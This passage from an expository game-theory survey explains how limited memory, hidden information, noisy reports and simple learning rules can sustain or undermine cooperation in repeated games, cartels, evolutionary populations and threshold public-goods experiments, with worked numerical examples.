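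Neyman models a player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. A machine that cooperates 99 times and then defects needs 100 states, because if it returned to an earlier state before defecting, it would repeat the same moves and never defect.

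Suppose both players must use machines with at least 2 and at most 99 states in a game of 100 rounds. Tit-for-tat is then a best reply to tit-for-tat. The only profitable deviation is to defect in round 100, and no permitted machine can count that far. Defecting in round 99 is possible but earns 5 and then 1, the same total as the 3 and 3 from cooperating. The University of Illinois lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity* give the general rule that, in a game of n rounds, tit-for-tat is an equilibrium if machines have at least 2 and fewer than n states.

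Surprisingly, the theorem shows that cooperation is still possible with machines that can easily count the rounds. Neyman states in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that for any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both machines have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. If k is 2 and 10,000 rounds are enough, the machines can have anywhere from 100 to 100 million states, and the players can average at least 2.5 points a round in equilibrium.

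Equilibria with large machines work by using up the spare memory. The slides describe a proof by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis in which the players first exchange "business cards", random sequences of moves that each must remember. They then even out any difference in score from the exchange and start cooperating. From time to time both must play back a combination of the two cards, and if either makes a mistake, the other defects for the rest of the game. A player who used some states to count the rounds would have too few left to remember the cards.

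Backward induction applies again when players have enough memory. Neyman proves that if the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds, at a high enough rate, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as with no limit on memory. In a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, a machine with 2^100 − 1 states, or about 10^30, can carry out any plan. If both players have such machines, they defect throughout. Limiting one player's memory can be enough to allow cooperation. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* requires only one of the two machine sizes to grow more slowly than exponentially for its cooperation result, provided that both are at least as large as the number of rounds.

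This is hard to believe as an account of why people cooperate. Halpern and Pass object that the strategies are very complex and need large machines, and people don't exchange random business cards to fill each other's memory. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* also objects that cooperation achieved by exhausting a machine's memory would collapse if there were any noise, even a single misread move in a recited card.

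Halpern and Pass get a simpler result by penalizing memory use instead of limiting memory. Each player sees the opponent's last move before choosing, so tit-for-tat needs no memory, while defecting only at the end requires tracking the round number. They also discount later payoffs. If each round counts for 10% less than the one before, the 2 points from a last defection in round 100 are worth about 0.00005 at the start, so a tiny penalty for using memory makes tit-for-tat an equilibrium. In a game of 10 rounds, the penalty would have to be about 0.7. Without discounting, it would have to be 2 for a game of any length.

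This result depends partly on how memory is counted. Suppose each extra state in a strategy slightly reduced a player's payoff. Against a tit-for-tat player, tit-for-tat and always cooperating both lead to cooperation in every round, but tit-for-tat has two states instead of one, so a player would switch to always cooperating. The opponent could then defect in every round. Economising on memory can thus remove the threat of retaliation that supports cooperation, as well as the counting of rounds that undermines it.

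### Cooperating without looking

People tend to trust a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper more than one who first asks how long it is. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, explain this with the envelope game. In each round, Player 1 gets an envelope containing the size of that round's temptation to defect and chooses whether to open it. Player 1 then cooperates or defects. Player 2 sees both choices and decides whether to continue the relationship. If Player 2 continues, there is another round with probability w.

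Let a be Player 1's payoff from cooperating. Defecting pays c_l when the temptation is low, which happens with probability p, and c_h when it is high. If Player 2 leaves as soon as Player 1 opens an envelope or defects, cooperating without looking is an equilibrium when

a/(1 − w) ≥ p·c_l + (1 − p)·c_h

The left side is what the whole relationship is worth to Player 1, and the right side is the average temptation. If Player 2 tolerates looking and leaves only after a defection, the relationship must instead be worth at least as much as the highest temptation, so the condition is a/(1 − w) ≥ c_h.

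For example, let a be 1 and w be 0.8, so that the relationship is worth 5 to Player 1. The payoff from defecting is 2 nine times in ten and 20 otherwise, an average of 3.8. Player 2 gains 1 when Player 1 cooperates and loses 10 when Player 1 defects. Opening an envelope ends the relationship, so Player 1 might as well then defect. This earns 3.8 on average, less than the 5 from never looking. Cooperating without looking is therefore an equilibrium, and it gives both players 5.

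Now suppose that Player 2 tolerates Player 1 looking. Player 1's best strategy is to open every envelope, cooperate when the temptation is low, and defect to take the 20 when it is high. This earns Player 1 about 10.4, but Player 2 loses 0.36 on average and would rather leave after the first round. Player 1 knows that Player 2 will leave, so Player 1 defects immediately. Both players end up worse off than if the envelope had stayed closed.

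The closed envelope helps for the same reason that not knowing the state helped in the one-shot game with two states. A player who doesn't know today's temptation responds to the average one. But Player 2 must be able to see that the envelope is closed, since a Player 1 who could peek secretly would do so. Hoffman and colleagues argue that people can often tell whether someone has looked, because deliberation slows a reply and sometimes shows in blushing or stammering. In an experiment they cite, readers judged people who returned a lost wallet without hesitation more favourably than people who hesitated first.

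Hoffman and colleagues argue that Player 2 has a reason to leave someone who looked, even if that person then cooperated. If there is even a small chance that Player 1 will look, Player 2 does better by paying attention to whether Player 1 looks. They also simulated populations in which strategies spread when they earn more. From random starting points, the populations settled on constant defection, cooperating without looking, or a mixture of cooperating with and without looking, under roughly the conditions that the equilibrium analysis gives.

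Not looking in the envelope earns trust only when occasional defections do a lot of harm. If a defection lowered Player 2's payoff by only 1 instead of 10, a partner who helped nine times in ten would still be worth keeping, and Player 2 would not need to care whether that partner looked.

### What players can see of the past

So far the players have seen each other's past moves perfectly. Now suppose two partners play the prisoner's dilemma with a 99% chance of another round after each one. They learn about each other's moves only from a public report, which is either good or bad. The payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 are averages, so neither partner can work out the other's move from one round's earnings. The report is bad 10% of the time when both cooperate and 30% of the time when one defects.

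The partners cooperate, but after a bad report, a random draw that both see decides whether they stop cooperating for good. Defecting gains a partner 2 points and raises the chance of a bad report by 20 percentage points, so a partner must lose 10 points on average after a bad report for the threat to deter defection. Even when both cooperate, they get a bad report one time in ten, so each loses an average of 1 point a round and earns 2 instead of 3.

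A sharper report lets the partners use a smaller threat. If a defection leads to a bad report 50% of the time instead of 30%, a loss of 5 points is enough to deter it, and the threat lowers the partners' average payoff by half a point a round, to 2.5. Michihiro Kandori proved in 1992 that sharper public signals of past actions never shrink the set of payoffs players can sustain. If one signal is a noisier version of another in Blackwell's sense, every payoff that is sustainable with the noisier signal is also sustainable with the sharper one. In the example, the partners could use a public random draw to overlook 45% of the sharper bad reports and treat 5% of the good ones as bad. The report would then count as bad 10% of the time when both cooperate and 30% of the time when one defects, as before. A person deciding alone can always blur information this way, and the partners can do it together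 because the draw is public.

Yet Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce had shown in 1991 that partners can gain from getting their reports late. Suppose the original, blurrier reports arrive in pairs after every second round, and the partners consider giving up only if both reports are bad. Both reports are bad 1% of the time if the two partners cooperate throughout, and 3% of the time if one of them defects once.

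| Reports | Chance of a possible break if both cooperate | Chance if one defects once | Cost of the threat per round | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry, after every round | 10% | 30% | 1 | 2 |
| Sharp, after every round | 10% | 50% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Blurry, in pairs after two rounds | 1% | 3% | 0.5 | 2.5 |

With paired reports, the loss after two bad reports must average 100 points to deter a single defection. The partners can make it that large because they expect about 100 more rounds, in each of which cooperation is worth 1.5 points more than mutual defection. The threat lowers the expected payoff by 1 point every two rounds. Defecting in both rounds would gain 4 points but raise the chance of two bad reports to 9%, adding 8 points to the expected loss.

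The delay is essential because partners who heard a good report after the first round would both defect in the second, knowing that no punishment could follow. Without the report, one threat deters defection in both rounds. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce found that when players are patient, shortening the delay or letting them act more often always reduces the scope for cooperation. Making the players more patient always increases the scope for cooperation.

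These results are consistent. In Kandori's comparison, reports arrive at the same time and players use them only to judge past actions. With an early report, a partner can also learn whether it is safe to cheat next. Information about the past helps cooperation when players can use it only to reward and punish, but it can harm cooperation when a player can also learn from it when or how to defect.

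Companies that fix prices face the same problem. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, show that a cartel can sometimes earn more if its members see only their own price and sales data, because better information helps a firm find a more profitable way to cheat. The usual view is that a cartel wants its members to share this data so that it can catch cheats. A 2017 version of the paper studies cartels that give each firm a home market to run as a monopolist.

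For example, suppose two firms form a cartel by agreeing to stay out of each other's home markets. Each earns a profit of 2 or 10 at home each period, with equal probability, depending on demand. The best price is the same in both cases. A firm can cheat by slightly undercutting the other at home, which lets it take that market's profit for one period. The victim notices at once because its own sales fall to zero, and from then on competition reduces both firms' profits to zero. A firm that can't see demand in the other's market expects to gain 6 by cheating. If the chance of another period is δ, it expects to lose 6δ/(1 − δ) in future profits, so the cartel holds if δ is at least 0.5. A firm that can see demand could cheat when the other market's profit is 10, so the cartel holds at full prices only if δ is at least 0.625. When δ is between these two values, the cartel can sustain full prices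 only if the firms can't see demand in each other's markets.

The example assumes that a victim can recognise cheating from its own sales. If sales sometimes fell to zero by chance, the firms would need to compare data to tell bad luck from cheating, and sharing could help the cartel. Wolitzky told MIT News that economists still lack a thorough account of when information makes collusion easier or harder. The question matters legally because firms accused of price-fixing can cite how little data they shared as evidence of innocence.

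Hiding a price can work the same way as hiding demand. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, study a ring of firms that decided in advance who would win each contract, and kept the winner's bid secret from the others when it feared cheating. Suppose the work costs 80 and the lowest bid wins. If everyone knows that the chosen winner will bid 95, a cheat can bid just below that and earn almost 15. If the winner instead picks a secret bid at random between 90 and 100, it still averages a profit of 15, but the best a cheat can do is bid 90 and earn 10. The published version (2026) estimates from the ring's bids that randomising may raise firms' profits by about 56%.

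Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, study an intermediary, such as a shared pricing algorithm, that observes demand or costs and discloses them selectively to maximise firms' collusive profit. The best policy is to report market conditions accurately up to a threshold and, when they are above it, to report only that they exceed it. This hides when undercutting would be most profitable. The firms then charge one price across a range of conditions, and in some of them that price is higher than a monopolist would charge.

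## Evolutionary and learning models

Players in the theory of repeated games reason about one another, while players in evolutionary models follow rules. A rule becomes more common when the people who use it earn more, so a population can reach cooperation without anybody understanding the game. Information still matters because it changes which rules people can follow.

### How rules spread by imitation

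In a typical model, each of 100 players plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma with all the others. From time to time, one player compares their average payoff with that of a randomly chosen player and copies that player's rule with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βD)), where D is how much more the other player earns and β is the strength of selection. If β is 10, a player copies someone who earns 0.1 more about 73% of the time, and someone who earns 0.1 less about 27% of the time. If β is 0, the probability of copying is 50% regardless of payoffs.

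Players sometimes try a new rule at random. If this happens rarely, the whole population usually follows one rule, and each new rule either dies out or replaces the old one, partly by chance. For example, a new rule that earns exactly as much as the old one takes over a population of 100 one time in 100.

### Seeing the environment

Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues used this process in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* to study whether players cooperate more when they can see which environment they are in. Two players meet in either a good or a poor environment. Cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 1.8 in the good environment and 1.3 in the poor one, so both are prisoner's dilemmas. The players' moves in one round affect which environment they face in the next, and 1% of their moves are mistakes.

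A player's rule specifies an action for each possible result of the last round: both cooperated, only the other defected, only the player defected, or both defected. Players who can't see the environment have 16 possible rules. Players who can see it can respond differently in each of the two environments, which gives them 256 rules, including the original 16. Kleshnina and colleagues define the value of information as the cooperation rate of a population that sees the environment minus that of a population that doesn't.

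The two games compared here differ only in how players leave the poor environment. In both, the good environment lasts only as long as both players cooperate. In the timeout game, the poor environment lasts one round whatever the players do. In the conditional-return game, the players leave it only if at least one of them cooperates there.

A rule called win-stay, lose-shift is important in both games. It cooperates if the two players made the same choice in the last round and defects if they made different choices. When two players who use it are cooperating in the good environment, one of them might consider defecting once and then returning to the rule. The table shows that player's payoffs until cooperation in the good environment resumes.

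| Round | Cooperate throughout | Defect once, timeout game | Defect once, conditional-return game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

In the timeout game, a player gains 0.2 by defecting against win-stay, lose-shift, so that rule can't sustain cooperation. Populations that can't see the environment have no better rule and mostly defect, but those that can see it find a harsher one, which cooperates in the good environment only after mutual cooperation and in the poor environment only after mutual defection. After a defection, this rule makes both players defect for two rounds and cooperate once in the poor environment before they resume cooperating in the good one. The defector gets 2.1 over four rounds instead of the 3.2 from continued cooperation, and informed populations cooperate consistently.

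In the conditional-return game, mutual defection keeps the players in the poor environment. This makes the punishment for defecting long enough that win-stay, lose-shift is stable without any information about the environment, and uninformed populations use it most of the time. Informed populations also cooperate often, but less than uninformed ones.

Informed players can also use win-stay, lose-shift, but they do worse because their larger set of rules contains near-copies of it. One of these differs only in what it does in the good environment after a player has defected against a cooperator in the poor one. Two players who normally cooperate reach that situation only if one mistake follows another within two rounds, so the near-copy earns almost the same as the original and can replace it by chance. But Kleshnina and colleagues show that, among the most common rules in informed populations,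 only win-stay, lose-shift and its exact equivalents leave no profitable deviation in any situation. Once the population has drifted to one of the other rules, defectors can sometimes take over. Uninformed players have no such near-copies, because any change to one of their four responses affects play after at most one mistake.

The extra information does harm here because the population tries out more rules, some of which seem harmless until defectors appear. In the card game, by contrast, information hurt the players because each knew the other had it.

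### How often ignorance helps

Kleshnina and colleagues then looked at every game of this type in which the current environment and the players' actions fully determine the next environment. Each game has six possible situations, since both players, one player or neither may cooperate in each of the two environments. Each situation leads to either the good or the poor environment, so there are 64 games. When selection is extremely weak, information makes no difference in 32 of them, raises cooperation in 16 and lowers it in 16.

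The even split between help and harm follows from a mathematical symmetry. With extremely weak selection, every rule is equally common whatever its payoff, and an uninformed population cooperates exactly half the time in every game. Swapping the roles of cooperation and defection in a game turns a cooperation rate of 55% into 45%, so every game in which information helps has a mirror image in which it does equal harm. Information tends to help if players who keep cooperating stay in the same environment, and to harm if players who keep defecting do.

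Under stronger selection, where payoffs matter, the symmetry disappears. Information makes no difference in 21 games and helps in a clear majority of the others. Ignorance can raise the cooperation rate in six games, when selection is strong enough and cooperation in the good environment is valuable enough. The maximum gain is less than 2 percentage points in four of these games, 9 points in the conditional-return game, and 13 points in a closely related game. In a search through 46,656 games with random changes of environment, information also helped in most cases, and the benefits of ignorance were often small.

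Chance can create a benefit of ignorance in a game that would otherwise have none. Suppose that any defection leads to the poor environment, and that mutual cooperation there restores the good one with probability q. With extremely weak selection, the value of information is

V = −3q(1 − q) / [64(1 + q)]

Information has no effect on cooperation if q is 0 or 1 and lowers it for every value in between. This effect is the average cooperation rate of the 32 rules that behave differently in this game, minus one half. The reduction is largest when q is about 0.41, at only 0.8 percentage points.

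The harm can be larger under strong selection. When q is 0.2, uninformed players use win-stay, lose-shift almost all the time. Informed players can use a variant, Ambitious win-stay, lose-shift, which defects after mutual cooperation if the environment is still poor. Against a partner who uses the original rule, the ambitious player wins some rounds but delays the environment's recovery, and earns slightly less than if both had used the original. The partner loses far more. The ambitious rule is therefore risk-dominant, and it spreads although it is worse for everyone. It also lets players who always defect invade. When q is larger, information tends to help again under selection this strong.

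The conditional-return result depends on the error rate, how likely the game is to continue, and how often players try new rules. The model also compares only the extremes in which everyone or nobody sees the environment. Other models, in which groups face an uncertain threshold, let players give up some of their payoff to learn the threshold.

### Rules of thumb for an uncertain world

Players may also be unsure how cooperating will affect their own payoff. In *Uncertainty about social interactions leads to the evolution of social heuristics*, van den Berg and Wenseleers (2018) simulated populations of 1,000 in which each individual played ten rounds with each of ten partners. Cooperating always gave the partner 2. Its effect on the cooperator varied between partners, from a loss of 3 to a gain of 1, with every value equally likely. Individuals saw this value with an error, whose size varied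 across simulations from zero to so large that the observation was worthless.

Each individual inherited either a rule of thumb that ignored the observation or a pair of rules with a cutoff for switching between them. Individuals who earned more had more offspring. After 10,000 generations, the results were as follows.

| | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals using a rule of thumb | 10.3% | 83.3% |
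| Average cooperation rate | 0.46 | 0.87 |

Under high uncertainty, the most common rule by far was to start by cooperating and then cooperate only if both players had done so in the previous round. Under low uncertainty, the most common pairs of rules cooperated readily only when cooperating was profitable in itself or cost less than 0.5.

The explanation is the same averaging that made ignorance useful in the one-shot game with two states. On average, cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2, which is enough for cooperation to evolve over ten rounds. When van den Berg and Wenseleers fixed the cost at 1 in simulations, they found similar rules and cooperation rates to those under maximum uncertainty. When they fixed it at other values, cooperation rates were high only up to a cost of about 1.2. If the average cost had been 2, uncertainty would presumably have spread defection instead.

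The uninformed population earns more than the informed ones, but by less than the cooperation rates suggest, because some of the extra cooperation costs 3 and gives only 2. Each player would earn an average of 1 per round if everyone always cooperated, and about 0.9 at the 90% cooperation rate of the most common rule of thumb. A population that cooperated only when the cost was below 0.5 would earn 0.84, and one that cooperated only when doing so was profitable in itself would earn 0.63. Informed players would earn the most, an average of 1.13, if they all cooperated whenever the cost was below 2. The informed populations did not evolve this rule because each individual gains by defecting when the cost is high.

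None of the simulated rules can count rounds, so no player can recognize the tenth round as the last and defect for that reason. Van den Berg and Wenseleers also note that real interactions differ in more than one way, and that the direction of the effect probably depends on the details.

### Whose payoffs a player looks at

People who copy their neighbours can cooperate more when they don't know how successful they are themselves. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*, studied players on a network who give up some payoff for every neighbour they help. When a player reconsiders their strategy, they look at the payoffs of some neighbours and are more likely to copy a successful one. They may also consider their own payoff, in which case they may keep their current strategy.

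Wang and colleagues derived how large the benefit of help must be, relative to its cost, for selection to favour cooperators. The table gives values from their formula for 100 players with four neighbours each.

| Neighbours a player looks at | Ratio needed if players ignore their own payoff | Ratio needed if their own payoff counts as much as each neighbour's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payoffs have no effect | Selection never favours cooperation |
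| 2 | 4.3 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 6.6 |

A cooperator who compares payoffs with a neighbour is at a disadvantage because their own help has raised that neighbour's payoff. If players leave out their own payoff and compare only their neighbours, the people being compared are typically two steps apart and don't help each other directly. Cooperators do well in this comparison because they tend to live near other cooperators.

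In this model, if players count their own payoff, looking at more neighbours makes cooperation easier. The conclusions can reverse when people play in groups instead of pairs, on networks where a player's neighbours are seldom neighbours of one another. Cooperation then does better if players rely more on their own payoff and look at fewer neighbours. By Wang and colleagues' formula, this can happen only in well-connected populations. In a population of 100, for example, each player would need at least 14 neighbours. All these results assume weak selection.

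False information is usually worse than missing information. In *Impact of misinformation in the evolution of collective cooperation*, Meng, Broom and Li (2023) placed players on a grid with empty sites. Players could move to a site that seemed to offer a better payoff, and then copied their most successful neighbour. In one area of the grid, defectors looked like cooperators to anyone thinking of moving there. This generally lowered cooperation, because players kept moving towards neighbours who turned out to be defectors, and stable clusters of cooperators never formed.

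Cooperation was slightly higher with misinformation when the temptation to defect was small. On a grid with four neighbours per site, where mutual cooperation has a payoff of 1, the temptation payoff has to be below 1.3. Below that limit, the false reports mainly affect defectors on the edge of a cooperative cluster. They leave for a place that looks better, land among other defectors, move on again and end up copying a cooperator. With six neighbours per site, the limit falls to 1.18, so misinformation is more harmful to cooperation in densely connected populations.

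### Rare mistakes favour the safe choice

In a coordination game, a population can settle on either equilibrium, and random mistakes eventually move it from one to the other. Suppose ten hunters in a village play the stag hunt with the payoffs used earlier. A shared stag is worth 3 to each hunter, and hunting stag alone earns nothing. A hare is worth 2.5 if the other hunter hunts stag, but only 1 if both hunt hare. Hunting stag is therefore better if more than two-thirds of the others do. Each hunter expects the others to do what they did last time and chooses the better reply, but makes a mistake 1% of the time.

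If everyone hunts stag, four mistakes in the same round are enough to switch the village to hare, which happens about once in 500,000 rounds. If everyone hunts hare, switching back takes seven mistakes in the same round, which happens about once in 850 billion rounds. In the long run, the village therefore hunts hare almost all the time, and each hunter then earns 1 instead of the 3 they would earn if everyone hunted stag.

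In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately H. Peyton Young, proved which outcomes are stochastically stable in models of learning with rare mistakes. An outcome is stochastically stable if the population still spends a substantial share of its time there as mistakes become vanishingly rare. In coordination games with two players and two actions, that outcome is the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is often not the best one. Slight private noise selects the same equilibrium in Carlsson and van Damme's games.

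### Less rational players

If good reasoning leads a population to the safe equilibrium, weaker reasoning might let it reach the better one. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) studies players on a network who choose whether to attempt a joint task. Attempting it gives a payoff of 1 − θ if the partner also attempts it and −θ if not, where θ is the task's difficulty. Staying out gives 0. One player at a time reconsiders, usually picking the option with the higher payoff given the neighbours' current choices. The parameter β measures how reliably players do this, from choosing at random when β is 0 to always choosing the best reply when β is infinite.

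They found that the lower β is, the less often everyone coordinates, and that more connections can make up for this. The β needed for reliable coordination is inversely proportional to the number of neighbours. For a given number of connections in a large network, spreading them evenly works best.

These results measure how often players coordinate, not how much they earn. If θ is above 0.5, attempting the task together is still best for everyone, but staying out is risk-dominant, and perfect repliers end up staying out. Two players facing a task with θ = 0.6 earn nothing in the long run if they reply perfectly. Under Wang and colleagues' formula with β = 5, they both attempt the task 25% of the time, both stay out 68% of the time and fail to coordinate the remaining 7%. Each earns an average of 0.08 per round. If they chose purely at random, each would lose an average of 0.05. A moderate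 amount of noise is therefore better for this pair than either extreme, though they still earn only a fifth of the 0.4 that constant cooperation would bring. When θ is below 0.5, perfect replies lead to the best outcome and noise only does harm.

Das Bairagya and Chakraborty (2025), in *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game*, argue that limited reasoning can lead players to cooperate. A player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability x imagines one outcome of cooperating and one of defecting, drawn with that probability, and picks the action whose imagined outcome is better, without calculating expected payoffs. Two such players end up cooperating from any starting beliefs except certainty of defection. Players who maximise expected payoffs can't take over a population of them, because nobody can do better than mutual cooperation.

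But the result relies on a change to the payoffs. In their game, exploiting a cooperator is worse than being exploited, because people care about their reputation. A player who imagines both being exploited and exploiting the other therefore cooperates. This makes the chance of cooperating x(2 − x), which is always above x. If x starts at 10%, it rises to 19%, 34% and 57% over the next three steps. In an ordinary stag hunt, being exploited is the worst outcome, so a player cooperates only after imagining that cooperation succeeds. The chance of cooperating is then x, and beliefs don't tend to rise. I think the changed payoffs explain most of the result.

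The result also depends on players imagining only one outcome for each action. If they imagine two, a population can again settle on defection.

### Learning from nothing but one's own payoff

A player might not know the payoffs, the other players' choices or even that there are other players. Economists call a learning rule completely uncoupled if it uses only the player's own past actions and payoffs. Such rules can do better than the best replies of better-informed players.

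*Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems* (Pradelski and Young, 2010) describes a rule that gives each player a mood. A player might be, for example, a commuter who usually drives the same way to work.

- **Content.** The commuter occasionally tries another route, and is more likely to adopt it the more time it saves.
- **Watchful or hopeful.** If the usual route gets slower or faster for no reason of the commuter's own, they wait a day to see whether the change lasts. If it gets faster and stays so, they become content with the new travel time. If it gets slower and stays so, they become discontent.
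- **Discontent.** The commuter tries a random route every day and at some point settles for the current one. This is more likely the faster the route is.

The theorem requires that any group of players short of the whole can affect the payoff of someone outside it, and that the game has at least one Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. If players experiment rarely enough, they then spend almost all their time in whichever of these equilibria has the highest total payoff.

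Pradelski and Young illustrate the rule with a coordination game in which each player gets 40 if both choose A and 50 if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 30 and the other gets 10. A is risk-dominant, so rare mistakes would lead a population of best repliers to A. Under the mood rule, it takes at least two experiments to disrupt either equilibrium, and A is no harder to leave than B. Once both players are discontent, they are more likely to settle for 50 than for 40, so they return to B more often.

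In a prisoner's dilemma, this rule leads to mutual defection, the only equilibrium. Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, changed the rule so that players reach the outcome with the highest total payoff whether or not it is an equilibrium. It works as follows, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and ε a small number:

1. A content player repeats their usual action, but experiments with probability ε^c, where c is a constant at least as large as the number of players.
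2. If a content player's action and payoff are both the same as before, the player stays content.
3. If either has changed, even for the better, the player stays content only with probability ε^(1 − u), where u is the new payoff. Otherwise the player becomes discontent.
4. A discontent player chooses at random every round, and becomes content with the current action with probability ε^(1 − u).

In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1/2 from mutual cooperation and 1/3 from mutual defection. A lone defector gets 2/3 and the lone cooperator gets 0. If a content player tries defecting, the other's payoff drops to 0, which almost always makes the other discontent. The discontent player then chooses at random, which changes the first player's payoff, and soon both are discontent. If ε is 0.001, two discontent players who happen to cooperate both accept this outcome with probability 0.001.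 They both accept each of the other three outcomes with probability 0.0001, so they settle on mutual cooperation about 77% of the time.

The gain from defecting never lasts long enough to matter. A player who knew the payoffs would see that defecting is better whatever the other does, so this is another case where ignorance allows cooperation. But the rule isn't in each player's own interest, and neither paper presents its rule as a description of how people behave. Both papers are mainly for engineers, who can build a rule into a machine. Marden and colleagues' example is a wind farm, where each turbine disturbs the wind reaching others in ways that engineers understand poorly. If every turbine follows the rule, the turbines should reach the settings that produce the most power for the whole farm.

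### The waiting time

Both theorems describe the limit as experiments become extremely rare, and getting close to that limit can take a very long time. In the prisoner's dilemma example, with c equal to 2, each player experiments once in a million rounds, so the pair changes its behaviour about once in 500,000 rounds. Raising the share of time spent cooperating from 77% to 97% requires ε to fall to one in a million, and the pair would then go about 500 billion rounds between experiments.

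In Pradelski and Young's coordination game, with the settings in their example and an experiment rate of one in a thousand, the players spend about 53% of their equilibrium time at B and 47% at A. For them to spend ten times as long at B as at A, the experiment rate would have to be 10^−50, or about 10^−8 with the most favourable settings that the theorem allows. Leaving an equilibrium takes two experiments in close succession.

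Other rules face similar limits in large groups. *How Long to Equilibrium?* (Hart and Mansour) shows that if players start out knowing only their own payoffs, the time they need to reach a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players. *How long to Pareto efficiency?* (Babichenko, 2014) proves the same for efficient outcomes that give every player at least what they could secure alone. These are worst cases, and some games are much easier. Pradelski and Young suggest that players who experiment more often might quickly reach approximately the right outcome, but leave this as an open problem.

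The village of ten hunters has the same problem. If it starts by hunting stag, it will keep doing so for about 500,000 rounds before mistakes tip it to hare, and a larger village would take far longer. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues study the type of learning that Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos use. They argue that when a group takes exponentially long to settle into its long-run pattern, that pattern is a less appealing prediction and the group's behavior along the way matters more. For most real groups, history probably matters more than stochastic stability.

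### Why win-continue, lose-reverse leads to collusion

The economists Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler studied a much simpler rule for competing firms, called win-continue, lose-reverse, that needs only a handful of rounds. Each period, a firm changes its output by a small step. If its profit rose after the last step, it moves in the same direction again, and otherwise it reverses.

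The two firms in the earlier example produce at no cost and sell at a price of 12 minus their combined output. If both know this and choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. Suppose instead that neither knows anything about demand or the other firm. Both start at 4 units, then Firm A happens to raise its output by 0.1 while Firm B lowers its output by 0.1, and both follow the rule from then on.

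| Round | A's output | B's output | A's profit | B's profit | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 | A up, B down |
| 1 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 16.4 | 15.6 | Both up |
| 2 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 15.2 | Both down |
| 3 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 16.4 | 15.6 | Both down |
| 13 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 18.6 | 17.4 | A down, B up |
| 14 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | Both up |
| 15 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 18.0 | 18.0 | Both down |

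In round 15 each firm's profit is slightly below 18, so both reverse direction. From then on, each firm's output stays within 0.1 of 3 units, the level that maximizes their joint profit. Their customers pay about 6 instead of 4.

The rule works because it synchronises the firms. When they move in opposite directions, the price stays the same, so the firm that expanded earns more and the firm that cut back earns less. Only the firm that cut back reverses direction, so both then expand. Once they move together, each firm's profit changes as if the two were a single company. Expanding beyond 3 units lowers both firms' profits, and cutting back towards 3 raises them. Both end up earning more because each mistakenly attributes the whole change in its profit to its own step.

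A firm that knew the demand curve and saw its rival make 3 units would make 4.5 and earn 20.25. Its rival's profit would fall to 13.5, and a rival with the same knowledge would expand too. If both firms kept responding this way, they would return to 4 units each. So in this market, information about payoffs helps customers and harms the firms.

The result depends on the firms adjusting at the same time. If one firm adjusted many times while the other held its output fixed, its profit would reflect only its own changes, and the rule would lead it to its best reply. If the firms took turns doing this, they would end up near 4 units each. Random swings in demand could also break the synchrony by making one firm reverse direction when its rival didn't. Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea have tested in the laboratory whether people who know as little as these firms behave this way.

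## Uncertain thresholds: theory, laboratory groups and simulation

Sometimes a group's contributions achieve nothing unless they add up to a certain amount. A village may need a minimum sum to build a high enough flood wall, and countries may have to cut emissions by a certain amount to keep the climate from crossing a tipping point. If everyone knows the target, each member has a strong reason to contribute their share, because one missing share can make all the others worthless. That reason is weaker if nobody knows the target, because one share more or less will probably not change whether the group reaches it.

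In the one-shot game with two states, players who didn't know the state could cooperate because their uncertainty averaged out the temptation to defect. When players don't know the target, their uncertainty averages out the punishment for defecting instead, which can turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

### What one more chip is worth

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied this with 400 participants in groups of ten. Each player had €31 and could spend up to €11 on poker chips, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer chips than the target, each player lost money. The target was 150 chips in two of the four treatments and equally likely to be any number from 100 to 200 in the other two. In each pair, the loss was a certain €15 in one treatment and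 uncertain in the other.

Suppose the target is 150 and each player buys 15 chips, the ten cheap ones and five at €1. Each ends up with €32.50. A player who skips a €1 chip saves 95 cents (the price minus the chip's own return) but loses €15, because the group falls one chip short. Buying 15 chips each is therefore an equilibrium. So is buying nothing, which leaves each player with €16.

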